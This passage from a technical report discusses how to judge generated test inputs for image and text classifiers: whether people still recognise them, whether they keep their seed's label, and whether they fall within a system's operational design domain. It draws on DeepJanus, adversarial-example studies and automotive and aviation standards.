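For MNIST, Riccio and Tonella let assessors choose one of the ten digits or "Not a handwritten digit", which would be the correct answer for the letter A. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, too many to list sensibly in a survey, so for those images they offered four answers: the expected class, the class the network had predicted, "Another real-world object" and "No real-world objects".

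In their experiment, the expected class was "pizza". If a generator alters an image of a pizza and the network then classifies it as "French loaf", an assessor might see any of the four things listed in the table.

| What the assessor sees | Answer | Does ImageNet have a class for it? | Is it recognisable as anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pizza | "Pizza" | Yes | Yes |
| A bagel | "Another real-world object" | Yes | Yes |
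| A giraffe | "Another real-world object" | No | Yes |
| Unconnected scraps of texture | "No real-world objects" | No | No |

The bagel and the giraffe both get the answer "Another real-world object", although ImageNet has a class for bagels and none for giraffes. If that answer counts as valid, the giraffe is valid, which contradicts the example in which a car is an invalid input for an animal classifier. If it counts as invalid, the bagel is rejected even though a correct label exists. Riccio and Tonella count an image as valid when assessors assign it a class within the problem domain, but this rule does not settle how to count "Another real-world object", because an assessor who chooses it has not named a class.

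Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, in *DEEPNAQQAL* (2026), collected new judgments on 480 ImageNet images from 96 crowd workers to train an automated validator. Following the 2024 benchmark, they offered eleven answers: the expected class, the eight classes that the network most often predicted by mistake, and the same two general options. With nine named classes, an assessor who sees a bagel is more likely to find "bagel" on the list. Only "No real-world objects" marked an image as invalid, so the giraffe would pass.

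Maryam and colleagues chose eleven options partly to make the ImageNet labels comparable with those for MNIST and SVHN, which also had eleven. However, the last option has a different meaning in the ImageNet survey. People reject the letter A in an MNIST survey because it is not a digit, but they accept a giraffe in the ImageNet survey because it is a real object. The percentage of valid images therefore measures whether people see a member of the task's classes in the MNIST survey, but only whether they recognise any object in the ImageNet survey.

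The CIFAR-10 survey in the 2024 benchmark also had no option for real objects outside the data set's ten classes. Assessors could choose one of those classes, all animals or vehicles, or "Not a real-world object". An assessor who saw a chair would have to either choose a wrong class such as "truck", which would make an invalid image count as valid, or say that a chair is not a real object.

#### How many judges must agree

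In the 2020 DeepJanus paper, Riccio and Tonella showed each image to one person. In 2022 they showed each image to two people and discarded it if only one of them recognised a class in it. The 2024 and 2026 crowd studies followed the same rule.

Discarding disagreements removes some unreliable answers, but it also removes many of the doubtful images. Suppose a share q of all possible assessors would find a class in an image, and two assessors are picked at random. Both accept the image with probability q², both reject it with probability (1 − q)², and they disagree with probability 2q(1 − q). If q is 0.9, the image has an 81% chance of counting as valid, a 1% chance of counting as invalid and an 18% chance of being discarded. If q is 0.7, these chances are 49%, 9% and 42%. A percentage calculated from the remaining images therefore mostly describes images that people found easy to judge.

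#### What counts as confident

In the DeepJanus study, twenty crowd workers looked at 180 digit images that one of two classifiers had misclassified. They named the digit from 0 to 9 and rated their confidence from −2, "not at all", to 2, "very confident". Riccio and Tonella counted an image as valid if the worker named the digit the image had been made from.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary test images | Images counted as valid | Average confidence for those images |
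|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 99.11% | 69 of 90 | 0.46 |
| Poorly trained | 84.34% | 82 of 90 | 1.52 |

On this scale, 0 means "borderline" and 1 means "quite confident". On average, then, the workers were less than "quite confident" about the valid images that the better classifier misclassified. Their ratings for these images varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.26, so some workers were sure and others were close to guessing. If validity requires a confident label, as in the 2022 definition, some of the 69 images would probably fail.

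The survey had no "not a digit" option, so a worker who saw only a scribble had to name a digit and could express doubt only through the rating. An image made from a 5 would have counted as invalid if any worker clearly saw a 6 in it, even though a clear 6 is semantically valid.

The later surveys asked which class an image showed and relied on agreement between two people, who can agree even when both are guessing. Maryam and colleagues omit the word "confidently" when they restate the definition, and require that experts be able to assign a label from the task's label set.

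### Nine of ten see a digit, six of ten see a 5

These choices can change the verdict on a single image. Suppose that ten assessors look at a picture made from a 5. Six answer "5", three answer "6" and one answers "not a digit". Two numbers summarise their answers:

- v(x), the share of assessors who name any class, is 0.9.
- c(x), the share who name the most popular class, is 0.6.

A tester who requires v(x) ≥ 0.8 will accept the image as semantically valid, but one who thinks a valid input should have a clear label, and so requires c(x) ≥ 0.8, will reject it. If nine people call a second image a 5 and one rejects it, v(x) is again 0.9, but c(x) is also 0.9, and few testers would doubt the label. The gap between v(x) and c(x) shows how much the people who recognise a class disagree about which one it is.

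If only two of the ten people assessed the first picture, the result would depend on which two were chosen. There are 45 possible pairs. In 36 of them, both people see a digit, so the image counts as valid. The other 9 pairs include the one person who saw no digit, so the image is excluded. No pair can make it invalid. Of the 36 pairs that accept the image, 15 agree on "5", 3 agree on "6", and 18, or half, disagree about whether it is a "5" or a "6".

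If only one assessor judged the picture, as in the DeepJanus study, it would have a 60% chance of keeping its label and a 30% chance of being read as a 6. The remaining assessor sees no digit and would have to guess if that answer were not an option.

### Truly ambiguous inputs

People can disagree about a picture's class because some were careless or could not see well, or because the picture fits two classes about equally well. In the second case, more assessors will not produce a single answer. Weiss, Gómez and Tonella, in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022), call an input truly ambiguous if it fits more than one class. Its correct label is a set of probabilities, such as 0.5 for "4" and 0.5 for "9", whereas an ordinary digit has a probability of 1 for one class.

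They built AmbiGuess, a generator of ambiguous images, and used it to test supervisors, which are programs that monitor a network and flag inputs it is likely to get wrong. The supervisors that best detected true ambiguity did worse on invalid, out-of-distribution and adversarial inputs, and vice versa. Ambiguous images therefore differ from invalid ones for supervisors as well as for people, and a test set that mixes the two can hide a supervisor's weakness on one of them.

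Some generators make ambiguous images on purpose. Kang and colleagues wanted Sinvad's images to lie between two classes for people as well as for the network. To see how close the images were to the network's boundary, they switched off random neurons and measured how much its confidence in each class varied, adding up the standard deviations over all classes. The result was 0.75 for 10,000 generated digits, compared with 0.14 for ordinary MNIST test images, which shows that the network's answers were unstable. But a network can be unstable on a digit that everyone reads easily. Kang and colleagues judged by inspection whether people would also hesitate, and a larger survey could give a different answer.

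An ambiguous image can still reveal a fault. If people are evenly divided between "4" and "9", neither answer is a clear mistake, but "7" is. Reporting 99% confidence in "4" is also open to criticism, since no reader could justify that certainty. If the seed was a 4, a generator that compares the network's answer with that one expected label will miss the overconfident "4" and report "9" as a failure.

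A different kind of doubt arises when an image contains more than one object. SVHN images occasionally include part of a neighbouring house number, so a person may clearly see both a 3 and a 7 but not know which one the label describes. Survey instructions can resolve this by asking for the digit in the centre, but they can't help when a single shape looks equally like a 4 and a 9.

### Text

A text can be natural without being semantically valid, and vice versa. Suppose a classifier sorts film reviews into positive and negative. "This cinema piece gladdens with muchness" is clumsy, but most readers would take it as praise. "It rained all afternoon" is natural English but belongs to neither class. "You have never seen a film like it" is also natural, but it could be praise or a warning.

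Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How Do Humans Perceive Adversarial Text?*, surveyed 378 people about texts in which automated attacks had replaced words until a classifier's output changed. The survey separated validity from naturalness. Validity was whether readers still gave the text its original class, which is a form of label preservation in this report's terms. Naturalness included whether the text was grammatical and whether it made readers suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues concluded that the attacks would be impractical wherever people check the text, and that smaller human studies had been too optimistic.

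These results come from attacks that substitute individual words. A current language model can rewrite a whole passage fluently, so clumsy wording is probably a less useful warning sign than it was in 2023. But a fluent rewrite can still change the class, for example by turning mild praise into indifference, and a reader who checks only whether the text sounds natural will not notice.

### Where human recognition is a poor standard

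The definition works best when ordinary people can do the task easily. In several important fields they cannot, so the condition h(x) ≠ none rejects inputs because people lack the skill to classify them.

#### Images that need an expert

Most people can recognise a chest X-ray but cannot say whether it shows pneumonia. If the task's classes are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", a crowd worker can assign neither with confidence, so every image would count as invalid. Radiologists are the obvious assessors, but they cost much more and disagree about difficult cases.

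When doctors disagree about a real patient's image, they can sometimes settle the question with a laboratory test or by following the illness over time. A generated X-ray has no patient to test or follow, so expert opinion about the image is often the only evidence available, unless the generator started from a real case and made only changes that could not affect the diagnosis.

#### Data that people do not read by eye

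A bank's network may predict from a row of numbers whether an applicant will repay a loan, but a person cannot tell the answer by looking at the row. A tester can still check that the row is possible, for example that the applicant has not been employed for longer than they have been alive. Such rules resemble the preconditions of ordinary software. They identify impossible rows but do not give the correct label for a possible one. Radar signals are similarly hard to judge. Engineers can draw them as pictures, but if a person sees no pedestrian in the picture, that is only weak evidence that the signal contains none.

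A written standard can sometimes replace human recognition. The driving network in the DeepJanus study produces a steering angle, so an assessor has no class to name. Riccio and Tonella instead used American road design guidelines, which recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet for traffic at 15 miles per hour, the speed of the simulated car. Of the 142 generated roads on which the well-trained network drove out of bounds, one met the guideline, and the radius of its tightest curve exceeded the minimum by less than five inches. For a poorly trained network, 56 of 229 such roads met it.

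This check is easy to run and gives the same result every time. It does not measure recognition, though, because a person would easily recognise a road with tighter curves than the guidelines recommend as a road. Some real roads have such curves, and a car may have to drive on them.

#### Systems that should see better than people

Developers sometimes build a network because people are not good enough at the task. Suppose a camera system has to read house numbers at night, in images so dark that people see nothing. If testers discard every image that people cannot read, they discard the images that developers built the system to read, and they cannot find out whether the system does better than a person.

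In the DeepJanus results, the images that fooled the better digit network were also hard for people, so requiring that people recognise each input confidently would discard more of its failures than of the weaker network's. That is reasonable if the developers promised only that the network would read digits as well as people do, but if they promised more, some of the discarded failures may be real faults.

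In such cases testers can sometimes establish the label from how they made the image, without asking anyone to read it. For example, they can photograph a house number in daylight, record that it is a 5, and then photograph the same sign at night. The sign still shows a 5, even if people see only darkness in the second picture. The same reasoning applies to a digitally darkened copy only if the darkening leaves enough information to distinguish a 5 from the other digits. An entirely black copy does not contain that information.

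## Label preservation: does the generated input keep the label of its seed?

An input x preserves the label of its seed s if h(x) = h(s), that is, if people would assign both to the same class. Generators that use the seed's label as the expected label for x rely on the assumption that x preserves it.

### When the expected label is wrong

When an image is generated from a handwritten 5, comparing the network's answer with the expected label "5" can give a correct or incorrect test result in several ways.

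| What people see | Network's answer | Generator's record | What really happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | "5" | Pass | Correct answer |
| 5 | "6" | Failure | True misclassification |
| 6 | "6" | Failure | Correct answer (false failure) |
| 6 | "5" | Pass | Wrong answer (missed failure) |
| 6 | "3" | Failure | Wrong answer, but "5" would be wrong too |

False failures make a network look less accurate than it is. They also do harm if developers retrain the network on reported failures, because a picture of a 6 labelled "5" trains it to misread sixes. Missed failures are harder to notice. Riccio and Tonella's survey could not have found any, because they showed their assessors only images that a generator had already reported as failures.

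A tester can ask people to check the reported failures and discard those that no longer look like a 5 to them. This removes the false failures, but it also removes the 6 that the network read as a 3, which is a real mistake. Relabelling keeps that mistake, because the tester replaces the expected label with the class that people see and scores the network again. To find missed failures, people would also have to label the passes, and generators exist largely to avoid that work.

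Most generators instead rely on similarity limits, which need no human time but work only if small changes preserve the label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, the generator discards images that differ too much from their starting image, by Euclidean distance or structural similarity, and people review the rest. On MNIST, reviewers accepted only 11 of 25 images as plausible digits. They accepted up to 20 of 25 when the generator also pulled its latent vectors towards their average, which makes images more typical. A similarity limit cannot help if the starting image, which is itself artificial, was already hard to read.

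Some comparisons of generators measure how much the input changed without checking whether it kept its label. *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators* (2025) ranks four tools by defect detection rate, attack success rate, perceptual difference and perturbation size, none of which measures whether a person would still give the image the seed's label.

### Steering angles

A network that steers a car outputs an angle, and exact equality would be too strict a condition. Let y(x) be the correct angle for input x. The label is preserved if

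|y(x) − y(s)| ≤ δ,

where δ is a tolerance that the tester chooses. Adding light rain to a camera image, for example, should hardly affect the correct angle.

The tolerance determines which reported failures a tester can trust. Suppose an answer counts as wrong if it is more than e away from the correct angle. The generator has only y(s), which may differ from y(x) by up to δ, so

|f(x) − y(x)| ≥ |f(x) − y(s)| − δ.

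Suppose the network's answer may be off by up to e, and the correct angle for the generated input may differ from the seed's by up to δ. The answer is certain to be wrong only if it differs from the seed's angle by more than e + δ. With e = 3° and δ = 2°, an answer 4° from the seed's angle might be only 2° from the correct one, which is within the allowed error. The generator should therefore report a failure only when the answer differs from the seed's angle by more than 5°.

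Small differences can also add up, because many generators keep altered inputs as seeds for later rounds. Five alterations that each change the correct angle by up to 2° can change it by 10° in total. Limits on pixel changes have the same problem, so a generator should measure each change from the original seed rather than from the previous version.

If altering the seed changes the road, the seed's steering angle is no longer a useful guide to the correct angle for the new input. In their DeepJanus study, Riccio and Tonella counted a failure when the simulated car drove out of bounds, a check that requires no expected angle.

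### Small changes that alter the class

Researchers who study adversarial examples, inputs that someone has deliberately altered to fool a network, usually make the same assumption as the designers of test generators. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, state it explicitly: a change Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε should leave the correct label as it was. The size ‖Δ‖ can mean different things. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the common choices are:

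- ℓ0, the number of pixels that change
- ℓ2, the Euclidean distance between the two images
- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single pixel

An image that breaks the assumption can produce a missed failure. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image x within the limit such that f(x) = f(s) but h(x) ≠ h(s). It is called invariance-based because the network's answer stays the same when it should change.

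In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) built a program that searches for such images in MNIST. The ℓ0 version can start from an 8, for example.

1. It takes training images of other digits and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to six pixels, and shears or resizes them.
2. It picks the result that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels, which might be a 3.
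3. It groups the pixels that differ strongly into clusters.
4. It applies different combinations of these clusters to the 8 and uses a generative model to choose the most convincing result.

The ℓ∞ version simply moves each pixel towards the target digit, by no more than the limit allows.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. Everyone agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new one. For the 2020 paper, one of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit. Tramèr and colleagues give these results:

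| Limit | Made by | Images with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 (about 26 of 784 pixels on average, where the label changed) | Program | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

The 55% and 21% may be slightly too high. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48% and 14% for the same images, although its table matches the later paper. The 48% fits the other ℓ0 counts, since 34 images kept their label and 18 produced no consensus. Either way, changing a few dozen pixels altered the label of about half the digits.

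These rates show that a limit of this size cannot guarantee that an image keeps its label. They do not predict how often an ordinary test generator changes a label, because the program was searching for such changes. A generator that searches for failures can also change labels unintentionally. If a network classifies digits well, an effective way to make it output "6" is to make the image look more like a 6. How well a tool preserves labels can also depend on the data set. In Riccio and Tonella's experiment, the faint noise that DLFuzz adds preserved 99% of labels on MNIST but only 50% on SVHN.

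#### Scores based on the wrong label

Tramèr and colleagues show how misleading the expected label can be by testing a network that is provably robust. The network's designers had proved that no ℓ∞ change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer for 87% of the MNIST test images. On the 100 images that the program had made within this limit, the network's answer matched the seed's label 96% of the time but the label that people gave only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, its answer matched people's label only 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network will give the seed's label even where people see another digit.

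Scoring by the seeds' labels can also reverse a comparison between networks. On the few-pixel images whose label had changed, an ordinary network agreed with people 80% of the time, while one designed to resist few-pixel changes agreed only 38% of the time. A tester who used the seeds' labels would give the ordinary network at most 20% on these images and could easily conclude that the other network was better.

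#### Photographs

Photographs have a similar problem when the object is small, because replacing it changes few pixels. Jacobsen and colleagues turned a tennis ball into a strawberry with an ℓ2 change of 23.2, which is smaller than a nearly invisible change of 24.3 spread over the same photograph. They acknowledge that the example is ambiguous, since the photograph contains two objects. Tramèr and colleagues cite another case, in which changing each pixel by at most 16/255 makes a picture of a cat look like a shower curtain print, while random noise of the same size does not. Both groups judged their photographs by inspection rather than by a survey, so their examples show that such changes exist but not how common they are.

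### Why a better distance does not settle the matter

Pixel norms are crude, but it is hard to replace them with a distance that matches human judgment. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

The idea behind the proof is that an aligned distance and one labelled example of each digit are enough to label any new digit correctly. A new 5 must be closer to the example of a 5 than to any of the other nine examples, so the nearest example always has the right label.

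A tester might settle for a limit that is safe for a particular seed. Tramèr and colleagues define the size of the smallest change that turns the seed into another class as

ε*(s) = min { ‖Δ‖ : h(s + Δ) is neither h(s) nor "none" }.

A change smaller than ε*(s) cannot produce a different class, but it could still make the image unrecognisable, because the definition excludes "none". Calculating ε*(s) requires h, which the tester does not have. The value also varies between seeds. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to turn into each other than others.

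A single limit for all seeds would have to be low enough for the most fragile one, so it would exclude many harmless changes. For example, moving a digit two pixels to the right changes some pixels at its edges from black to nearly white. This exceeds even the generous ℓ∞ limit of 0.4, though nobody would read the digit differently.

### Measuring how much change people tolerate

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) propose that if a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the network's either. They use a five-step method to measure the limit on such changes instead of assuming one.

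1. **Choose the transformations.** They collected 50 from two software libraries and used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to find those relevant to safety. They tested eight, including frost, blur, noise, and changes in brightness and contrast.
2. **Measure the visible change.** Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one can hide it, so the setting of the brightness control is a poor guide. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an automated estimate of how much image quality survives, where 1 means no loss. The visible change is Δv = 1 − VIF, or 0 if people could not notice the change or if it improves the image.
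3. **Ask people.** About 2,000 participants saw images for 200 milliseconds each and answered "car" or "not car". For every transformation of ImageNet photographs, there were 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, with five answers per image. Nobody saw two versions of the same photograph.
4. **Find the limit.** They sorted the pairs by Δv and used a statistical test to find where people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
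5. **Test the network.** They applied random transformations within the limit and required the network to be at least as accurate on the results as on the originals.

The amount of change people tolerated varied widely. On ImageNet photographs, they tolerated blur up to a Δv of 0.98 and frost up to 0.84, but random colour changes only up to 0.48. On the smaller, coarser images of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost was 0.61. None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. Adding noise within the human limit lowered the accuracy of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, from 99.53% to 99.08%.

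Hu and colleagues also define a requirement for testers who have no correct labels. It compares the network's predictions on altered images with its predictions on the originals, within a limit based on how consistently people answered. A network's results on the two requirements can differ. One network ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for consistency.

#### What the limits cover

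A limit measured this way describes a group of images, not each image in it. A small, dark car may vanish under frost that leaves most cars easy to see, but the altered photograph keeps the label "car". Some failures within the limit may therefore come from images in which nobody could see the car. On the other hand, the brief exposure may make the limit too strict, since people with more time would probably tolerate more change.

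The limits also apply only to the question that participants answered. Identifying a car's model is harder than deciding whether a photograph shows a car, so it would presumably tolerate less blur. Limits estimated from random subsets of the ImageNet results agreed with those from the full set, so testers can reuse the limits for similar photographs. However, a new task or data set requires a new experiment.

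Δv suits changes such as noise, blur and loss of contrast. These resemble the effects of bad weather or a poor camera, and they usually hide an object rather than turn it into another. Δv therefore helps little with generators that search a latent space and can redraw a 5 as a 6.

Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the approach to 14 kinds of corruption, with severity ranging from the original image to one in which nothing is visible. They found a larger gap between networks and people than earlier tests had. They also found that some corruptions affect human perception in similar ways, so testers could need fewer experiments.

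### Counting valid and label-preserving failures separately

*Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* gives the most detailed figures for generators that use latent spaces. It compares variational autoencoders, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many small steps. The researchers combined each kind of model with the same search program and applied it to five tasks: MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, and the ImageNet classes "teddy bear" and "pizza".

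Each of the 15 generators started with 100 seeds. The autoencoders encoded real test images, while the GANs and diffusion models created artificial images of a requested class. The program dropped any seed that the classifier under test did not assign to the expected class. It then altered the seed's latent vector to minimise

σ_expected(x) − max σ_i(x),

where σ_expected(x) is the classifier's confidence in the expected class and the maximum runs over all other classes. A negative value means that the classifier now prefers another class. The search stopped at the first such image, or after 250 rounds. The researchers ran every search twice, with a small and a tenfold larger initial step.

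Two people assessed each reported failure under the survey rules described earlier, and the benchmark then counts how many of the valid images kept the expected label. Adding up its results over all three models and both step sizes gives these totals:

| Task | Reported failures | Valid | Valid and label-preserving | Share of failures that preserve the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 338 | 203 | 103 | 30% |
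| SVHN | 379 | 132 | 54 | 14% |
| CIFAR-10 | 351 | 173 | 84 | 24% |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 371 | 320 | 149 | 40% |
| ImageNet, pizza | 380 | 349 | 244 | 64% |
| **Total** | **1,819** | **1,177** | **634** | **35%** |

About two thirds of the reported failures were valid, but only about one third were true misclassifications. People recognised something in 86% of the teddy bear images but saw a teddy bear in only 40%. Part of this gap arose because the ImageNet survey counted any real object as valid.

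The expected label was wrong for the other 543 valid images. The benchmark's totals do not show how often the classifier agreed with the assessors on these images, so some may be false failures and others real mistakes that relabelling would recover. Some labels may also have been wrong from the start, because the classifier under test, not a person, checked the seeds.

#### Effects on the comparison of generators

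Ranking models by reported failures can give a different order than ranking them by failures that preserve the label. On SVHN with the larger step, the diffusion model produced 95 failures and the GAN 83, but only 4 of the diffusion model's failures preserved the label, compared with 15 of the GAN's. The best model also depended on the dataset. Over both step sizes, 14% of the diffusion model's failures on MNIST preserved the label, compared with 45% of the GAN's. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 40% for the diffusion model and 8% for the GAN.

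The researchers found no clear evidence that the larger step reduced validity or label preservation. Across all tasks, 55% of valid images kept their label with the small step and 53% with the large one. This does not show that large changes are as safe as small ones, because the step was only a starting value. The program doubled it whenever the search stopped improving, and changes accumulated from round to round, so a search that started with the small step could end up just as far from its seed.

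Published label-preservation rates also use different denominators. With the larger step on MNIST, the autoencoder produced 36 label-preserving images, which is 49% of its 73 valid images but 36% of its 99 reported failures. The benchmark reports the 49%. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) defines label preservation as a share of all generated tests and separately reports how often assessors answered "Unsure". The two papers' percentages are therefore not directly comparable.

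### Label preservation and semantic validity

If people supply the labels, label preservation implies semantic validity. The seed belongs to some class, so h(s) ≠ none, and if h(x) = h(s), then h(x) ≠ none. The reverse does not hold, because a clear 6 made from a 5 is valid but has lost its label. The implication also holds for each assessor, because anyone who answers "5" has named a digit. The share of assessors who see the seed's class therefore cannot exceed the share who see some class.

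This affects how testers should word a survey. "Which digit do you see, if any?" measures both properties. "Is this still a 5?" measures only label preservation, since people would answer "no" to both a clear 6 and a scribble. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* correctly takes a high label preservation score as a sign that the tests remain semantically valid, but a low score would not show that they were invalid.

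#### Labels that come from the scene

The implication can fail if the label comes from a record of the scene, as it did for the house number photographed at night. Suppose a classifier labels the road user ahead as a pedestrian, a cyclist or a car. A simulator places a pedestrian on the road, and the tester adds fog until the picture is uniformly grey. Let g(x) be the class in the simulator's record. The pedestrian is still there, so g(x) = g(s) and the scene label is preserved, but people recognise nothing, so h(x) = none.

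The result changes if the classifier also has a class for an empty road. People would then probably answer "nobody ahead", which would make the image semantically valid. Their label would differ from the seed's, although the simulator's record would still match it. A tester therefore needs to state which source of labels a preservation rate uses.

Hu and colleagues use both sources. They keep the original label on an altered photograph however strong the frost or blur, as with the pedestrian in the fog, but they test networks only within the range where people still recognise the altered photographs about as well as the originals. The grey picture, like an entirely black copy of a house number, lacks the information needed for a correct answer, so a wrong answer is not evidence of a fault in the classifier. If a car drives on at full speed when its camera shows only grey, the tester has to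 look for the fault in the system that controls the car.

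## Operational relevance: could the deployed system meet this input?

If a car's camera shows only grey, how much a tester should worry depends partly on whether anyone will drive the car in fog that thick. Operational relevance requires x ∈ O, where O is the operational design domain. O describes situations, but a test input x may be only an array of pixels. For images, x ∈ O must therefore mean that at least one situation within O's written conditions could produce x through the system's own camera.

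### A specification and a probability

An input either belongs to O or does not, while the operational profile p_op assigns each input a probability. An input can therefore belong to O and still be very unlikely. Suppose a manufacturer designs an automated car for roads with light snow. A picture of a motorway in light snow belongs to O wherever the car is sold, but such scenes are common in Oslo and almost unknown in Seville.

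An input can also be common in use but outside the domain. A company that built its digit reader for handwritten forms may find that one customer in fifty types the answers. Typed digits are outside O, but the reader will receive them every day. The developers never claimed that it could read typed digits, but if it misreads one, the company still has a wrong number in its records.

ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the standard numbered ISO 34503, has three terms for the conditions around an automated vehicle:

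- The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developers designed the system to work safely.
- The target operational domain is the set of real conditions in which people will expect it to work, for example those of a particular city.
- The current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at this moment.

A vehicle has to compare current conditions with its design domain while it drives. If it is about to leave the domain, it can hand over to a person, switch to a reduced mode or perform a manoeuvre that minimises risk. None of the three definitions includes a frequency, so a manufacturer can specify all three domains without knowing how often conditions such as rain occur.

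The standard mainly concerns vehicles that drive themselves under limited conditions. ISO treats the domain of a "level 5" vehicle, which can drive itself everywhere, as unlimited. For such a vehicle, requiring inputs to belong to O excludes nothing that could happen on a road, so testers can use only p_op to decide which inputs deserve more attention.

### When the picture cannot settle membership

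Developers can make one condition of the domain depend on another. In an example from ISO 34503, a car may travel at up to 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain. The same picture of a wet road is inside the domain if it was taken at 35 km/h and outside it if it was taken at 60 km/h. Another example limits heavy rain to two minutes, so the same picture could be inside the domain in the first minute and outside it in the third. A tester who has only the image can show at most that some permitted situation could have produced it.

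Vague wording also enlarges the domain. Under ISO 34503, a developer who writes "rain" has included every intensity of rain. If the system can handle only light rain, below 2.5 mm per hour, the developer must state that limit. Otherwise a test in heavy rain is relevant, and a failure there counts against the system.

Inputs outside the domain can still make good tests. ISO 34503 calls for tests inside the domain, across its boundary and outside it. Outside the domain, the right response may be not to switch on, so the behaviour a tester should expect depends on whether the input is in O. A classifier tested alone has no option to stay off, so these tests need the larger system around it.

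### What current documents ask of test data

The vocabulary of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. ISO 34503, first published in August 2023, takes its basic terms from a joint ISO and SAE version of that document. It requires developers to check how much of the operational design domain their test scenarios cover.

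ISO's *Road vehicles* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) covers safety-related AI in mass-produced road vehicles. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) summarises its requirements and applies them to a network that finds traffic signs on British roads. Test cases must adequately verify the safety requirements "within the specified input space of the AI system", and each needs a criterion for passing or failing. If the network meets a requirement in only part of that space, its developers must report this to the people responsible for the larger system.

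Hawkins divides the input space into two parts. The semantic input space is the environment, which developers describe with an operational design domain structured according to ISO 34503. The syntactic input space covers the format of the sensor data, such as image size and resolution.

Hawkins assesses the data by four criteria: relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Data are relevant to the extent that they represent the environment and the vehicle in which the network will run. In his example, the images must adequately represent what the vehicle's camera sees, given the camera's type and position on the car, and must show only signs that exist on UK roads.

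Aviation guidance on machine learning is still developing. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes what it expects in a concept paper, whose second issue dates from March 2024. EASA (2026) invited comments on a proposed third issue until 12 August, and still called it a proposal in a paper for a September conference.

In the second issue, EASA asks developers to set quality requirements for all training and test data, including relevance to the intended use, completeness, representativeness, a traceable origin and independence between the training and test sets. Test data should ideally be real, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of normal flight. Generated inputs can therefore supplement real test data but not replace them. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model, because the detailed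 model can produce all their test data.

### Why training data differ from use

If developers could draw their training data at random from future use, p_train and p_op would be the same distribution, and a good estimate of training density would also measure how common an input is in use. In practice, the two distributions differ for several reasons.

Rare conditions may be missing from the collected images. Hawkins's example starts with about 52,000 images. If a condition affects one image in 100,000, the probability that none of 52,000 independent images show it is (1 − 0.00001)⁵²⁰⁰⁰, or about 59%. The probability is higher if many of the images come from the same drives, because images from the same drive share the same weather.

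The data may also include inputs from outside the domain. Hawkins's images came from German roads, and the developers had to find and remove signs that do not apply in the UK. A validator trained on the original collection would have learned to accept those signs. In exceptional cases, EASA allows developers to give a network a wider range of some parameter than the system will need, because this can improve its performance.

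Developers also often change the proportions on purpose. Hawkins requires an equal number of examples of each sign. His example had far more speed limit signs than necessary, so the developers used only some of them, and they merged several rare wildlife warnings into one class. Balancing helps a network learn uncommon signs, but the training set no longer reflects how often each sign appears on the road. Hawkins notes that verification data should not be balanced.

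The camera can also differ from the one in the deployed system. Hawkins accepts images from another camera because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. EASA lists a change of camera between design and use among the possible sources of error, along with collecting data from a single source and deleting supposed outliers. A deleted image may be the only example of a rare but real condition. Even a training set that matches current use can become outdated as the environment changes.

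### Conditions attached to each test

Testers who work with driving scenes usually record the conditions of each test and compare them with the written domain. ISO 34503 sorts the conditions into scenery, such as the type of road; environmental conditions, such as rain and light; and dynamic elements, such as other traffic. In a simulator, the tester knows these values because somebody set them. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) defines a domain through the parameters of the data rather than through scenarios.

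Recorded conditions contain no information about individual pixels. If DLFuzz adds noise to a picture of a dry motorway at noon, the altered picture keeps the labels "dry", "motorway" and "daylight". It remains inside the domain according to those labels, even if no camera would ever produce that noise.

Artificial weather creates another gap between the label and the picture. In Hawkins's example, the developers added fog to images with simple mathematical models, and glare and rain with generative AI. They then measured how much haze they could add before the network's mean average precision, a combined score for detecting and locating signs, fell below 0.90. The chosen network met this requirement up to a haze setting of 0.5. This setting is a parameter of the image-editing method, not a visibility in metres, so a tester still has to work out how thick a real fog it represents.

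### Coverage of the domain

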